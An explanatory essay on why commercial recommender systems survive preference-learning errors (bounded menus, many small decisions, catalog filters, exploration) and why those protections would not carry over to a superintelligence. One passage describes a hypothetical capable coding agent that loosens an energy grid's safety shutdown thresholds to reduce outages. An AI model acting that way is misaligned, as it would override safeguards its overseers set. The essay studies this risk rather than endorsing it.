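# Why commercial preference learning tolerates errors that a superintelligence could not

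## How commercial systems learn preferences, and what their success is taken to show

Preference learning means inferring what people want from their clicks, ratings, comparisons or other behaviour, and choosing outputs accordingly. Its most familiar commercial form is the recommender system, software that selects or ranks items from a catalog for a user, such as films, news stories or restaurants. Billions of people use these systems every day and ignore most of what they are shown, yet the companies still make money. Researchers who worry about superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every domain that matters, face a problem that looks related. A superintelligence would need goals that people could live with, and nobody knows how to write those goals down. The success of commercial preference learning raises the question of how much of this problem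 companies have already solved.

### What the systems learn from

A recommender has no direct access to what a person values, so its designers train it on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for those values. Some proxies come from deliberate acts. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of the field, mentions upvotes, left and right swipes and reports of offending content as controls through which users express their values. But *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) points out that feedback on real platforms is mostly implicit. It consists of clicks, purchases and viewing time, which users produce without intending to express a preference. This is partly because explicit controls take effort to use. Vendrov and Nixon, writing on how to bring recommenders closer to users' values, give the example of Facebook's News Feed, where users could have the site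 rank particular friends' posts higher. Almost nobody did, because creating and managing such settings took too much thought.

Commercial preference learning can be crude. In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, Griffith describes a system that recommended job advertisements through collaborative filtering, which meant finding people who had looked at the same jobs as the user and recommending what else they had liked. "People like you" meant little more than people interested in the same jobs, and Griffith concedes that the idea sounds naive when spoken aloud. Developers of language models also use preferences, training their models on rankings and comparisons of outputs, as IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, explains. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

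A proxy can differ greatly from what it is meant to measure. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) models users who spend considerable time on content that offers them little in the long run, and so unintentionally signal that they want more of it. A system trained on viewing time will treat that signal as their actual preference.

### The loop, and how to count its errors

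The contextual bandit is a standard mathematical description of a recommender. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payout rates and can find the best one only by playing. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) model the choice of news stories on Yahoo's front page as a problem of this kind.

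The loop has four steps. The system observes a context, made up of features of the current visitor (past activity, declared demographic details) and of each article in the pool. It chooses one article based on the payoffs it has seen so far. It then receives a payoff of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. Finally, it updates its selection rule with the new observation and repeats the process for the next visitor.

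The system records a payoff only for the article it showed, not for others the visitor might have clicked on. It must therefore sometimes show an article that looks inferior to find out whether visitors will click on it, so some of its errors are deliberate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this can reduce users' satisfaction in the short term, and they treat the tradeoff between gathering information and getting clicks as the central difficulty of the problem.

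Regret is the measure of what all these errors cost, the deliberate ones included. It is the total payoff lost compared with a reference policy, here the policy of always choosing the best available article. Over *T* decisions,

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu_t^{*} - \mu_t\right),$$

where the starred term is the expected payoff of the best article available at decision *t*, and the term without a star is the expected payoff of the article that the system chose.

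Suppose three visitors arrive. For the first, the best article in the pool has a 10% chance of a click, and the system shows that article. For the second, the best article has an 8% chance, and the system shows one with 5%. For the third, the best has 12%, and the system shows one with 6%. Always showing the best article would yield 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.30 expected clicks. The system's choices yield 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.21, so its regret is only 0.09 expected clicks, even though it chose wrongly for two of the three visitors.

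Regret is a sum, so a hundred thousand trivial errors can add up to the same figure as one ruinous error. Regret is also measured in units of the proxy, such as clicks. A system that always shows the articles people click on most has zero regret, even if those people later wish they had skipped them.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, use "value learning" for two different projects. Narrow value learning aims at useful behaviour in one domain. A system might learn which dishes somebody likes, or how to schedule a meeting that suits everyone, and its designers make no promise about what it would do elsewhere. Ambitious value learning aims to learn the criteria by which people judge situations good or bad, in a form that still holds in situations no one has met. More data would not be enough to get from narrow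 to ambitious value learning, because people may not have formed any criteria for a sufficiently new situation, and then their past behaviour contains no answer to learn.

Narrow and ambitious preference learners differ partly in degree. A domain can be as small as lunch or as large as someone's whole life, and a narrow learner whose domain covered every possible situation would behave much as an ambitious one should. News recommendation is close to the small end of this range. Li and colleagues needed to predict which articles in a pool a visitor would click on, and even complete success would not have shown what the visitor wanted from the news or from life more broadly.

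There is a respectable case that a superintelligence could rely on narrow learning and might never need a full theory of human values. People have instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and keeping control of the machines they use. A system that learned these goals well could pursue them with great ingenuity while leaving the ultimate questions to its users and asking them for guidance as circumstances changed. However, it would need a dependable grasp of what "keeping control" means, including in circumstances its users had not foreseen, which requires much more information than a log of clicks contains.

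### The argument from commercial incentives

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has made the best-known attempt to connect profitable recommenders with the goals of a superintelligence. In a 2015 *Quanta Magazine* interview, "Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer," he imagined a household robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and puts the cat in the oven. He thought one or two such incidents would make people lose confidence and stop buying robots, so he saw "a huge economic incentive to get it right".

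The fullest version is in Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Russell argues that a single domestic robot would put its whole industry out of business if it failed to understand that a cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. Makers of personal digital assistants also have a reason to get preferences right, since an assistant that quickly adapts to its owner's complicated preferences is a better product. Russell thinks there is plenty of data to learn from, because people have written about and filmed an enormous number of human actions, along with other people's reactions to them. He expects the technology for building models of human values from this record to exist long before superintelligence does. One technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes behaviour and infers the reward behind it. For example, a robot that sees its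 owner make coffee every morning learns something about when its owner values coffee.

Together, these points make a serious argument. Companies profit from learning human values and have the data to do it. Their products enter the home gradually, and each generation needs to learn more of those values than the last. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, the industry will have had years of paid practice at learning human values, which is what a superintelligence requires.

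Russell himself claims less. Right after describing the incentives, he lists difficulties: people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, so their actions do not always reflect their values. For example, when someone loses at chess without meaning to, a naive observer might infer that they wanted to lose. In a short essay for Edge, he gives economic incentives as one of five reasons for optimism, after admitting that researchers do not yet understand how much the harm from small errors in value alignment may grow as decision-making improves. In the Quanta interview he asked, without knowing the answer, whether systems that behave well will continue to do so as they become more intelligent, or will need better and better value functions to "clean up all the loose ends".

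Russell is more guarded about markets in the later *If We Succeed* (2022). He still expects economic incentives to favour rigorous standards early on, because a failure damages the whole industry as well as the culprit and the victim. He is less hopeful about enforcing those standards against people who mean harm. He also doubts that the market alone would separate good ways of deploying AI from bad ones, partly because of network effects and harms to outsiders.

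The cat example also shows how the incentive is supposed to work. A robot cooks a cat, word spreads, customers stop buying, and any firm that wants to sell household robots afterwards has to build a better one. The loss is dreadful for one family but small for the world, everybody can see it, and the people who need to respond are alive and still control their money. A firm may foresee the disaster and prevent it, and fear of ruin is a good motive for trying. But the firm also needs a method, and recommender systems have relied on the loop that Li and colleagues describe, in which the system learns by making mistakes.

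### Whether recommenders satisfy preferences at all

The argument assumes that recommenders give people what they want. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) doubt that anyone has justified this claim. Researchers usually describe a recommender as estimating a user's preferences and using the estimate to recommend good items. Khosrowi and Beck note that this description relies on a moral theory, that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off. They call the resulting justification "severely undertheorized and defective". In their view, research on recommenders lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and instead makes vague appeals to economic theories that decades of work in the behavioural sciences and philosophy have contradicted.

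*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) finds that AI researchers who try to learn human preferences often take for granted rational choice theory, which draws on the economists' tradition of inferring preferences from choices. But similar behaviour can hide different preferences. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) observes that two people who visit the same places can differ widely in how they weigh the journey against the enjoyment, yet collaborative filtering captures only the similarity of their behaviour. The paper recommends that when it is doubtful that a suggestion would leave the traveller better off, the recommender should either stay out of the decision or prefer a more conservative option, one less likely to end in a bad experience.

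This only partly undermines the optimist's case. Khosrowi and Beck attack a justification, and a field can lack a theory of welfare while selling products that people are glad to have. Almost anyone would prefer Netflix's suggestions to a random selection from its catalog. But revenue alone shows only that a company has predicted or steered behaviour profitably. Concluding that it has learned what its customers value requires a further premise, and Khosrowi and Beck make a fair case that nobody has properly defended one.

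### Success where errors cost little

Another reply grants the optimist that recommenders do learn preferences, roughly and on the whole. But companies have measured that success where errors do little harm, and their measurements may be no evidence of how well preference learning would work where errors do serious harm.

If a shop's recommender makes a thousand suggestions a day and four hundred are bad, the shop can still prosper when each bad suggestion loses it one cent, because the damage is only four dollars a day. If one bad suggestion in ten thousand bankrupted the shop instead, it could expect to last about twenty-five days at the same error rate, even though it knew its customers just as well. The first shop could not have seen this danger in its accounts, because profit reflects the error rate multiplied by the cost of each error, and that cost was always tiny.

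Three conditions limit the harm from errors. Each action can cause only a bounded loss. The system makes many small decisions, so no single one matters much. The operator corrects errors before the losses become serious.

Together they describe something close to what alignment researchers call a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions matters much, only average behaviour over a long period. The idea also has a formal version that comes with a guarantee. In a high-stakes setting, one or a few decisions can cause a catastrophe, so good average behaviour is not enough. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues look for guarantees that after a certain period a system "makes zero significant mistakes". They grant that this may seem extreme for typical uses of machine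 learning, but hold that safety-critical systems need it. One technique they consider produces a set of possible answers that contains the true one about 95% of the time. That would be an excellent result for a news page, but they judge it insufficient for their purposes.

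## A limited menu of actions

A recommender can do very little. Its action set, meaning everything it is able to do at one decision, consists of the items it may show, so a system that picks news stories cannot send anyone an email or spend their money. That limits the damage from any single choice. Let *A* be the menu and *v*(*a*) the value to a particular person of seeing item *a*. The loss from showing *a* then satisfies

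$$\max_{b \in A} v(b) - v(a) \;\le\; \max_{b \in A} v(b) - \min_{b \in A} v(b),$$

so it cannot exceed the gap between the best and the worst item on the menu. The gap is the same for a superb system, an untrained one, and one that a saboteur has set to pick the worst item every time. Suppose a restaurant app lists five places. Dinner at the best would be worth $40 to a certain diner, and dinner at the worst would leave the diner $10 worse off than staying at home. No bug in the app's choice of restaurant can cost this diner more than $50 in one evening.

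The values in the formula must measure how good or bad each option actually is for the user. Clicks lie between 0 and 1, so a loss measured in clicks never exceeds 1, even if an article persuades a reader to stop taking their medicine. The real loss stays small only if the menu contains no such articles. A small gap between the options also doesn't guarantee that any of them is good. If all five restaurants on a menu are dreadful, the user will have a bad dinner whichever one the app picks. The formula also covers only one choice at a time, so it leaves out any harm that builds up over months of exposure.

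### What each stage of the pipeline excludes

Large recommenders usually choose items in stages. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes the traditional arrangement as a cascade of retrieval, pre-ranking and ranking. Somebody has to admit items to the catalog before the cascade starts, and at some point rules filter out items the company does not want to show.

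Admission to the catalog excludes the most options, because the only thing a recommender can do is show an article, film or product that someone has put there.

Retrieval, or candidate selection, cuts the catalog down to a shorter list. A common method represents users and items as points in a space and takes the items nearest to the user, which drops whatever looks unlike the user's past choices. Ranking then scores the candidates more carefully, often after a preliminary round that uses less computation, and most drop out because the screen has room for only a few. Both stages exclude items that the user seems unlikely to respond to, which are not necessarily the items that would harm the user.

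A filter, by contrast, checks a recorded fact about an item, so a mistaken estimate of the user's tastes doesn't affect whether the item passes. *Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Katsman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google engineers, gives examples such as showing only products in stock, or only videos from the past week. This is true whether the software applies the rule to the retrieved candidates or restricts the search in advance.

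If the preference model failed completely, retrieval and ranking could pass along the worst item in the catalog, but admission and filters would still work. Admission and filters therefore limit how large a loss can be, and the learned retrieval and ranking stages affect how far below that limit a typical loss falls.

### The Yahoo front page in 2009

The news study by Li and colleagues is old, but it shows how a small, carefully chosen menu helps a preference learner. The most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page featured four articles at a time and gave one of them a large picture and a summary. The articles came from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour. The researchers wanted an algorithm to choose the article for the prominent position so as to maximize clicks.

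In May 2009, for a random share of visits, Yahoo highlighted an article drawn at random from the pool. It could presumably take this risk on one of the most visited pages on the internet because its editors had already approved everything in the pool. The researchers tuned their algorithms on about 4.7 million of these visits from one day and compared the algorithms on about 36 million from one week.

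The researchers compared the algorithms on a log of past visits instead of on live visitors, replaying the log one visit at a time. If an algorithm picked the article that the visitor had seen, they kept the visit and recorded whether the visitor had clicked. Otherwise they discarded the visit. A companion paper, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011), proves that replay gives unbiased results when visits are independent and the pool of articles stays fixed. Yahoo's pool did change, but the paper reports that the method was stable in practice and agreed well with live tests.

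The researchers' own algorithm, LinUCB, estimates how likely a given visitor is to click on each article and adds a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for articles with little data. It then picks the article with the highest total. The bonus favors unfamiliar articles until visitors have tested them. This would be reckless if an unfamiliar option could do serious damage, but here the worst result the algorithm measured was a visitor not clicking.

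LinUCB's click rate was 1.795 times that of the random policy, which used no information about the visitors or the articles' popularity. Choosing at random therefore lost about 44% of the clicks that LinUCB would have received, since 1 − 1/1.795 ≈ 0.44. Yahoo kept the absolute click rates secret, so nobody outside the company can say how many clicks that was.

Much of the gain did not require learning about individuals. A policy that always showed the article with the best overall click rate, which the researchers could identify only in hindsight, scored 1.615 and achieved more than three-quarters of LinUCB's improvement over random choice. Personal preferences added about 11% to that score. The editors had made the pool good enough for random choice to be tolerable, but the random policy's score is an average over the pool, so it does not show how many clicks would have been lost by showing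 the least popular article.

### Larger menus and the selection of errors

Li and colleagues recognised that their pool of articles was small. If Yahoo offered more articles, or let software choose them, even its traffic might not be enough to test them all properly. To imitate this, the researchers let the algorithms learn from only part of the data. With 1% of it, LinUCB's score fell from 1.795 to 1.382. A variant that applied what it learned about one article to others scored higher, at 1.482.

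A larger menu causes trouble even when the individual estimates are no worse. Suppose that a shop's recommender assigns each product an estimated value

$$U = V + X,$$

where *V* is the product's true value to the customer and *X* is the error. The recommender shows the product with the highest *U*. That product tends to have a high *V*, but it also tends to have a high *X*, because an overestimate helps a product win. The more products there are, the more extreme the largest error among them is likely to be.

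How fast the largest error grows with the number of options depends on how errors are distributed. A normal distribution makes extreme errors very rare, and if its mean is zero, the expected largest error is about 1.9 standard deviations for 20 options and 4.9 for a million. Extreme errors are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, where the chance of an error falls off more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets bigger. One example is a power law with tail exponent 2, where the chance of an error at least a given size falls to a quarter when that size doubles. Under this power law, the largest error grows roughly as the square root of the number of options.

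| Number of options | Expected largest error, normal (in standard deviations) | Expected largest error, power law with exponent 2 (smallest possible error = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1,770 |

From the first row to the last, the normal figure grows about 2.6 times and the power-law figure about 220 times.

A large error does not always mean a large loss. If all the products are equally good, the customer loses nothing when the recommender picks the most overestimated one. A bigger menu can even help the customer, although the recommender overestimates its top pick by more. Suppose that true values and errors are independent and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. On average, half of the top pick's apparent advantage is then real. With 20 products, the customer gets one that is about 1.3 standard deviations better than average,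 and with a million, about 3.4.

With heavy-tailed errors this benefit can disappear. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse a system that accepts only options whose estimated value exceeds a threshold. They assume that the errors are independent of the true values. If the errors have sufficiently heavy tails and the true values have lighter ones, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the accepted options back towards the average of all options, because almost every option that passes a very high threshold does so because of a huge error. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, this average rises indefinitely with the threshold.

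"Catastrophic" here means only that the result is no better than an option picked without any optimisation. On Yahoo's front page, that would be the random policy, with its 44% loss of clicks. This would be a commercial embarrassment, but the editors' choice of articles would still protect readers.

The result can be worse when errors depend on true value. An article with a misleading headline gets a high estimate because the headline makes it sound better than it is, so a recommender that selects hard for clicks could end up with articles that are worse than average. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors seem not to be independent of true value in practice. They also describe a case in which only middling options have errors. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but strong selection still settles on the middling options.

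Their own experiments were on reward models, which score the outputs of language models during training. In two such models the scores looked mostly light-tailed, although they could not search every possible output for extreme scores. They also mention that a finite set of options cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because one of the errors must be the largest, but this offers little protection when that error is enormous.

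Recommenders that predict clicks are better protected against large errors. A click probability lies between 0 and 1, so if a system keeps its estimates within that range, no estimate can be wrong by more than 1. Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded proxy prevents the collapse they describe, but they warn that imposing bounds can create a new error. A stock-trading system whose rewards are capped at a maximum and minimum would have no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond those limits. For a news page, the bounds do little harm to the proxy because the stakes of a single click are small.

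### How low the worst outcome can go

Besides containing estimation errors, a proxy may omit things that people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when optimising such a proxy leaves people worse off than before. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, the proxy covers only some of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources. A system that keeps raising the proxy eventually takes resources from the attributes the proxy omits.

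Their example is a content platform whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, representing users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard to measure, and well-being is harder still. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The best possible outcome is 5 for each attribute, for a total of 20. Fully optimising the proxy instead gives about 7.1 to revenue, 7.1 to engagement quality and nothing to the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, the platform starts with high diversity and well-being. Total value rises, levels off and then falls below where it began.

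With these numbers the damage is limited. No more resources can be taken from diversity and well-being once they reach zero, so total value settles at about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in other cases the damage has no limit. If at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy will eventually push total value below any given level. The theorem requires that any sufficiently large change to the world be either impossible or undesirable, which happens, for example, when each further gain in an attribute adds less and less value relative to the resources it takes.

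A catalog can limit how far an omitted attribute falls. If editors have checked every article, even the least diverse and least wholesome selection will contain only articles that passed. The proxy may still omit most of what readers value, but the system has few ways to sacrifice those things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a stronger protection, in which the system must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard to achieve when the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown. An editor can reject an article that looks harmful without having such a list.

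In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) find a similar benefit in limiting what a system can do. They prove, under their assumptions, that when a system pursues outcomes under a flawed objective, random or simple behaviour is safe and catastrophe comes from competence. They imagine a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, in charge of the code for an energy grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, but a highly capable one rewarded for reducing outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns.

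Marklund and colleagues also prove that some proxies containing very little information about people's preferences can still do better than an uninformed default, as long as the system optimises them gently enough. They restrain the system by penalising departures from default behaviour. A catalog is cruder because it removes options altogether, but it involves the same trade, giving up the good that the missing options could do in order to avoid the harm. That loss is small for a news page but would be much larger for a superintelligence, whose main attraction is that it could devise plans nobody had thought to list.

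### Catalogs that anyone can add to

At Yahoo, editors decided how bad the worst article in the pool could be. On a platform that accepts public uploads, that depends much more on the contributors. The *OneRec Technical Report* describes Kuaishou's catalog as "billion-scale" and "ever-growing". No editorial staff could watch a billion videos before admitting them, so such a platform has to rely on filters and moderators, which remove only the harmful material they detect.

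Uploaders also respond to the proxy. If a platform rewards viewing time, some will make videos that hold people's attention without giving them much in return, and will copy whatever works. People on an open platform look for the proxy's errors on purpose, test them and upload more items that exploit them, whereas in the statistical argument above, errors were accidents that became more extreme as the menu grew. A million videos from competitors who study the ranking system may therefore contain worse errors than a million chosen at random. The worst item on the menu still limits the loss from one choice, but the operator no longer knows what that item is.

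### Recommenders that generate their outputs

Some newer recommenders generate recommendations much as a language model generates text, which at first seems to remove the menu. Kuaishou's OneRec replaces the separate retrieval and ranking stages with a single model. When Kuaishou reported on it in 2025, OneRec handled about a quarter of the queries in the company's main app and its lighter version. Kuaishou credits it with raising the time people spent in the main app by 0.54% and in the lighter version by 1.24%.

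OneRec's outputs nevertheless refer to videos in the catalog, and the model cannot make new ones. The company first gives each video a semantic ID, a code of three tokens ordered from coarse to fine, so that similar videos share the beginning of their codes. The model reads a user's history and generates the code of a video that the user might like. Ordinary software then looks up the code and plays the video.

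A recommender that generates video codes can still produce a code that matches no video, or one that matches a video the company does not want to show. Su and colleagues warn that, without intervention, such models will confidently recommend items that are out of stock, out of date or under legal restrictions. A code with no match usually does little harm because there is nothing to play, although the system may generate only such codes and return no recommendations. A code for a restricted video is more serious because the lookup will find the video.

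The standard remedy is to restrict the model while it generates the code. The software stores the permitted codes in a prefix tree, which lists the tokens that may follow each beginning. Su and colleagues give an example in which each code has three tokens, and each token can be 1, 2 or 3. Suppose only three of the 27 possible codes, 1-2-1, 3-1-2 and 3-1-3, belong to permitted items. After the model generates a 3, the software sets the probability of every token except 1 to zero. After 3-1, it allows only 2 or 3. The model cannot generate any of the other 24 codes, whatever probabilities it gives them.

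Su and colleagues used this method on YouTube to restrict a model to 20 million recent videos. An earlier implementation had doubled the time needed to generate recommendations, while theirs accounted for only 0.25% of generation time. They believe this was the first strict constraint of its kind in a generative recommender at production scale, and they note that such recommenders, including OneRec, were already widespread in industry without it. So a production system can draw its recommendations from a catalog without a guarantee that every output is a permitted item.

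Engineers disagree about how much such a guarantee adds. *One Model, Two Markets* (2026) reports that its model, which recommends both ordinary items and advertisements, generated only advertisements that matched real items across four test datasets, without any restriction during generation. But a perfect test score is weaker than a rule that makes invalid codes impossible, and four datasets cannot represent a constantly changing catalog of a billion videos. *ZeroGR* (2026) observes that rewarding valid codes during training makes invalid ones rarer but does not rule them out. It also finds that existing systems that adapt their restrictions to each request cannot guarantee that every result obeys them.

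Some systems now generate an entire page of results, including its layout. *LEGIT* (2026) points out that a fixed prefix tree of the catalog cannot express some of a page's rules. The menu is also far larger. Choosing ten items in order from a catalog of 1,000 gives about 10<sup>30</sup> possible pages. Editors who had approved all 1,000 items would have seen almost none of those pages. If a system wrote the articles itself, editors could check even less in advance, because an article would not exist until a visitor arrived to read it.

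## Many small decisions

A limited menu caps the loss from one choice, but a recommender makes an enormous number of choices, and its operator has to accept the total loss. Good recommendations don't make up for bad ones. If a restaurant app sends one person to a dreadful dinner, that person gains nothing when the app sends someone else to a good one. Loss is measured against the best item on the menu, so it is never below zero, and each further decision either leaves the total unchanged or raises it.

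Large numbers also make the total cost of bad suggestions predictable. A shop that knows roughly what that cost will be next year can allow for it in its prices, as it does for theft and breakages, though this doesn't help the customers who get the bad suggestions.

### How closely an operator can predict the total

Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a reprint of a paper from 1963, derives the standard result. It limits the probability that a sum of independent, bounded quantities ends up far from its expected value. Losses are independent if knowing some of them reveals nothing about the others. Suppose that *N* independent losses each lie between 0 and *c*, and let *L* be their total. In the two-sided form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, for any margin *t* above zero,

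$$P\left(|L - E[L]| \ge t\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{Nc^2}\right).$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for *t* gives the margin within which the total falls with at least 95% probability:

$$t = c\sqrt{\frac{N \ln 40}{2}} \approx 1.36\,c\sqrt{N}.$$

For a million decisions, the actual total lies within about 1,358 times *c* of its expected value. That margin is about 0.14% of the largest possible total, which is a million times *c*.

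The shop from the opening section, where four suggestions in ten are bad and each bad one loses a cent, can expect to lose $4,000 over a million suggestions. With 95% probability, its actual loss will be within $14 of that. Hoeffding's limits depend only on the number of losses and the ends of their range, so the shop can work out this margin from *N* and *c* without knowing how its losses are distributed.

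When losses are rare, Hoeffding's margin can be much larger than the expected loss. If only one suggestion in ten thousand were bad, the expected loss over a million suggestions would be $1, but the margin would still be $14. Sharper inequalities exist for such cases, but using them requires more information than the ceiling on each loss.

The prediction is also much more accurate for the operator than for any one customer. For a customer who uses the shop's suggestions ten times, the same formula gives a margin of about 4.3 cents on a possible total of ten cents, which is too wide to predict much. The average can also improve while some customers lose money. If a new version of the recommender saves 99% of customers one cent each and costs the other 1% fifty cents each, the average customer gains about half a cent.

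### Errors that point the same way

Hoeffding's margin describes chance variation around the expected loss. It gives no protection if the operator has the expected loss wrong. A systematic error is one that points the same way across many decisions and so accumulates. Suppose the operator's forecast of the loss is off by *b* + *e<sub>i</sub>* on decision *i*, where *b* is a constant bias and the *e<sub>i</sub>* are independent random errors with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. The average error over *N* decisions is then

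$$b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i .$$

The random part of this average has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*N*, which shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate, while the bias stays at *b*. In the total, the random part grows in proportion to √*N* and the bias contributes *bN*.

Suppose the shop estimates its average loss at 0.4 cents per suggestion, but the true average is 0.5 cents.

| Number of suggestions | Loss the shop forecasts | Margin for chance variation (95%) | Extra loss from the bias |
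|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4 | $0.43 | $1 |
| 1,000,000 | $4,000 | $14 | $1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | $4 million | $429 | $1 million |

As the shop makes more decisions, this bias costs it more but also becomes easier to spot. If the shop records its losses correctly, a $1,000 gap is obvious because chance would account for only about $14 of it.

*From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured a bias in the video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, by comparing the clicks that the feed's ranking model predicted with the clicks that users made. For items in categories that a user had seen recently, the model predicted 1.042 clicks for every actual one. For items in categories new to the user, it predicted 1.147. At that rate, the model overpredicts by 147,000 clicks for every million real clicks on unfamiliar items, and by 1.47 million for every ten million. Fan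 and colleagues explain that when the model has no record of a user's interest in a category, it relies on how people who already engage with that category tend to respond, which is too optimistic for someone who has never chosen it.

The engineers could find this error because Taobao logs every click. If the bias lies in the proxy itself, so that people click on things they later regret, the click log will match the predictions and the operator will see nothing wrong.

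Independence can also fail without any constant bias. A large recommender serves all its users with much the same model, so one faulty update can spoil millions of recommendations on the same afternoon. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the average error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of only 0.01, the average of a million decisions has a standard deviation of 0.1*σ*, the same as the average of a hundred independent ones. Adding another billion correlated decisions would barely reduce it. A company can therefore get much less protection from averaging than its number of recommendations would suggest.

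Recommendations also influence later recommendations, because the system learns from what users do. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a video platform that serves the average user about 400 videos a day. A campaign changed the ranking of at most one recommendation in 400 for the users it targeted. Their total usage rose by about 2% during the campaign week, and their usage at night by nearly 15%. Some effects on engagement lasted several weeks. The paper concludes that the recommender itself had adapted to the campaign. The experiment measured engagement and not losses, but it gives good reason to doubt that 400 recommendations in a day are 400 independent trials.

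A related theorem, Azuma's inequality, applies even when each decision depends on earlier ones. It guarantees that the total loss stays close to the sum of the losses expected at each step, given everything that happened before that step. But if the recommender gradually learns to make worse suggestions, those expected losses rise, and the theorem guarantees only that the total will be close to the larger sum.

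### Paying for information

A recommender can remove a systematic error by collecting data that would expose it, which means showing people items it predicts they will like less. Suppose its top-ranked video has an 8% chance of a click, and a new video has a 10% chance but an estimate of only 5%. If the recommender always shows the video with the highest estimate, it will never show the new one, and the error will go uncorrected. Over a million visits, it will lose 20,000 clicks. Showing the new video to 2,000 visitors would measure its click rate to within about 1.3 percentage points. If the low estimate turned out to be right, the test would have lost about 60 clicks.

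The system is more likely to correct an overestimate than an underestimate, because it shows the overestimated item and records the poor response. An overestimate can still persist where data are scarce. Taobao's model trains overwhelmingly on items that users were shown, most of them from categories those users already know.

Large companies manage exploration as a budget. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao et al., 2025) describes a Google system that distributes billions of impressions (single showings of an item to a user) among millions of new items. New items compete for this reserved traffic only with each other, not with established items. The engineers limit both the total traffic and the total cost of exploring, and they try to make as many items as possible "discoverable", which means the main recommender has learned enough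 about an item's potential audience to recommend it at least a minimum number of times.

Giving every new item the same traffic would waste much of the budget. Some items would find an audience without help, others would fail anyway, and a few would succeed with slightly more. The engineers therefore trained a model to predict how much traffic each item needs. Items with poor prospects still receive some, in case the model is wrong. The paper reports that the system is in production and traffic shifted towards less popular items as intended, but it gives no figures for the benefit to users or to the company.

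Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) give more detail about the drawbacks and potential benefits of exploration in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*. They worked on an unnamed commercial platform with billions of users, where their recommender selected hundreds of candidates from ten million items and a separate system ranked them for display. They sorted the items into 10,000 topics. During training, they multiplied the reward for a recommendation by four if it led a user to enjoy something from a topic that the user had not touched in the past week.

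On past data, this kind of change seemed to make the recommender less accurate. A score for how well its top fifty choices matched what users wanted fell from 0.070 to 0.063, while a score for choices that were both surprising and welcome rose from 0.037 to 0.044. The researchers then ran a six-week live test. Users' overall enjoyment, as the platform measured it, improved significantly, and users came back on more days. They also interacted with a wider range of topics than the comparison group, and this difference grew over the six weeks.

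Chen and colleagues also pushed the recommender to spread its choices more evenly over the catalog. This increased variety but did not significantly improve enjoyment, and a stronger version did slightly worse in the live test. In a separate two-week test, they kept the extra reward and also marked the items in each user's history that had been surprising and welcome. More of the casual users, those active on one to four days in a fortnight, then became core users. If returning to the platform is a sign that users welcomed the recommendations, some of those counted as errors in the accuracy score were welcome.

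Exploration also benefits users who take no part in it, which makes its value hard to measure. In an ordinary A/B test, a company divides its users at random between the old version of a system and a new one. Both groups draw on the same catalog, so when exploration in one group finds a good new video, the system can recommend it to the other group. Comparing the two groups therefore misses part of the benefit.

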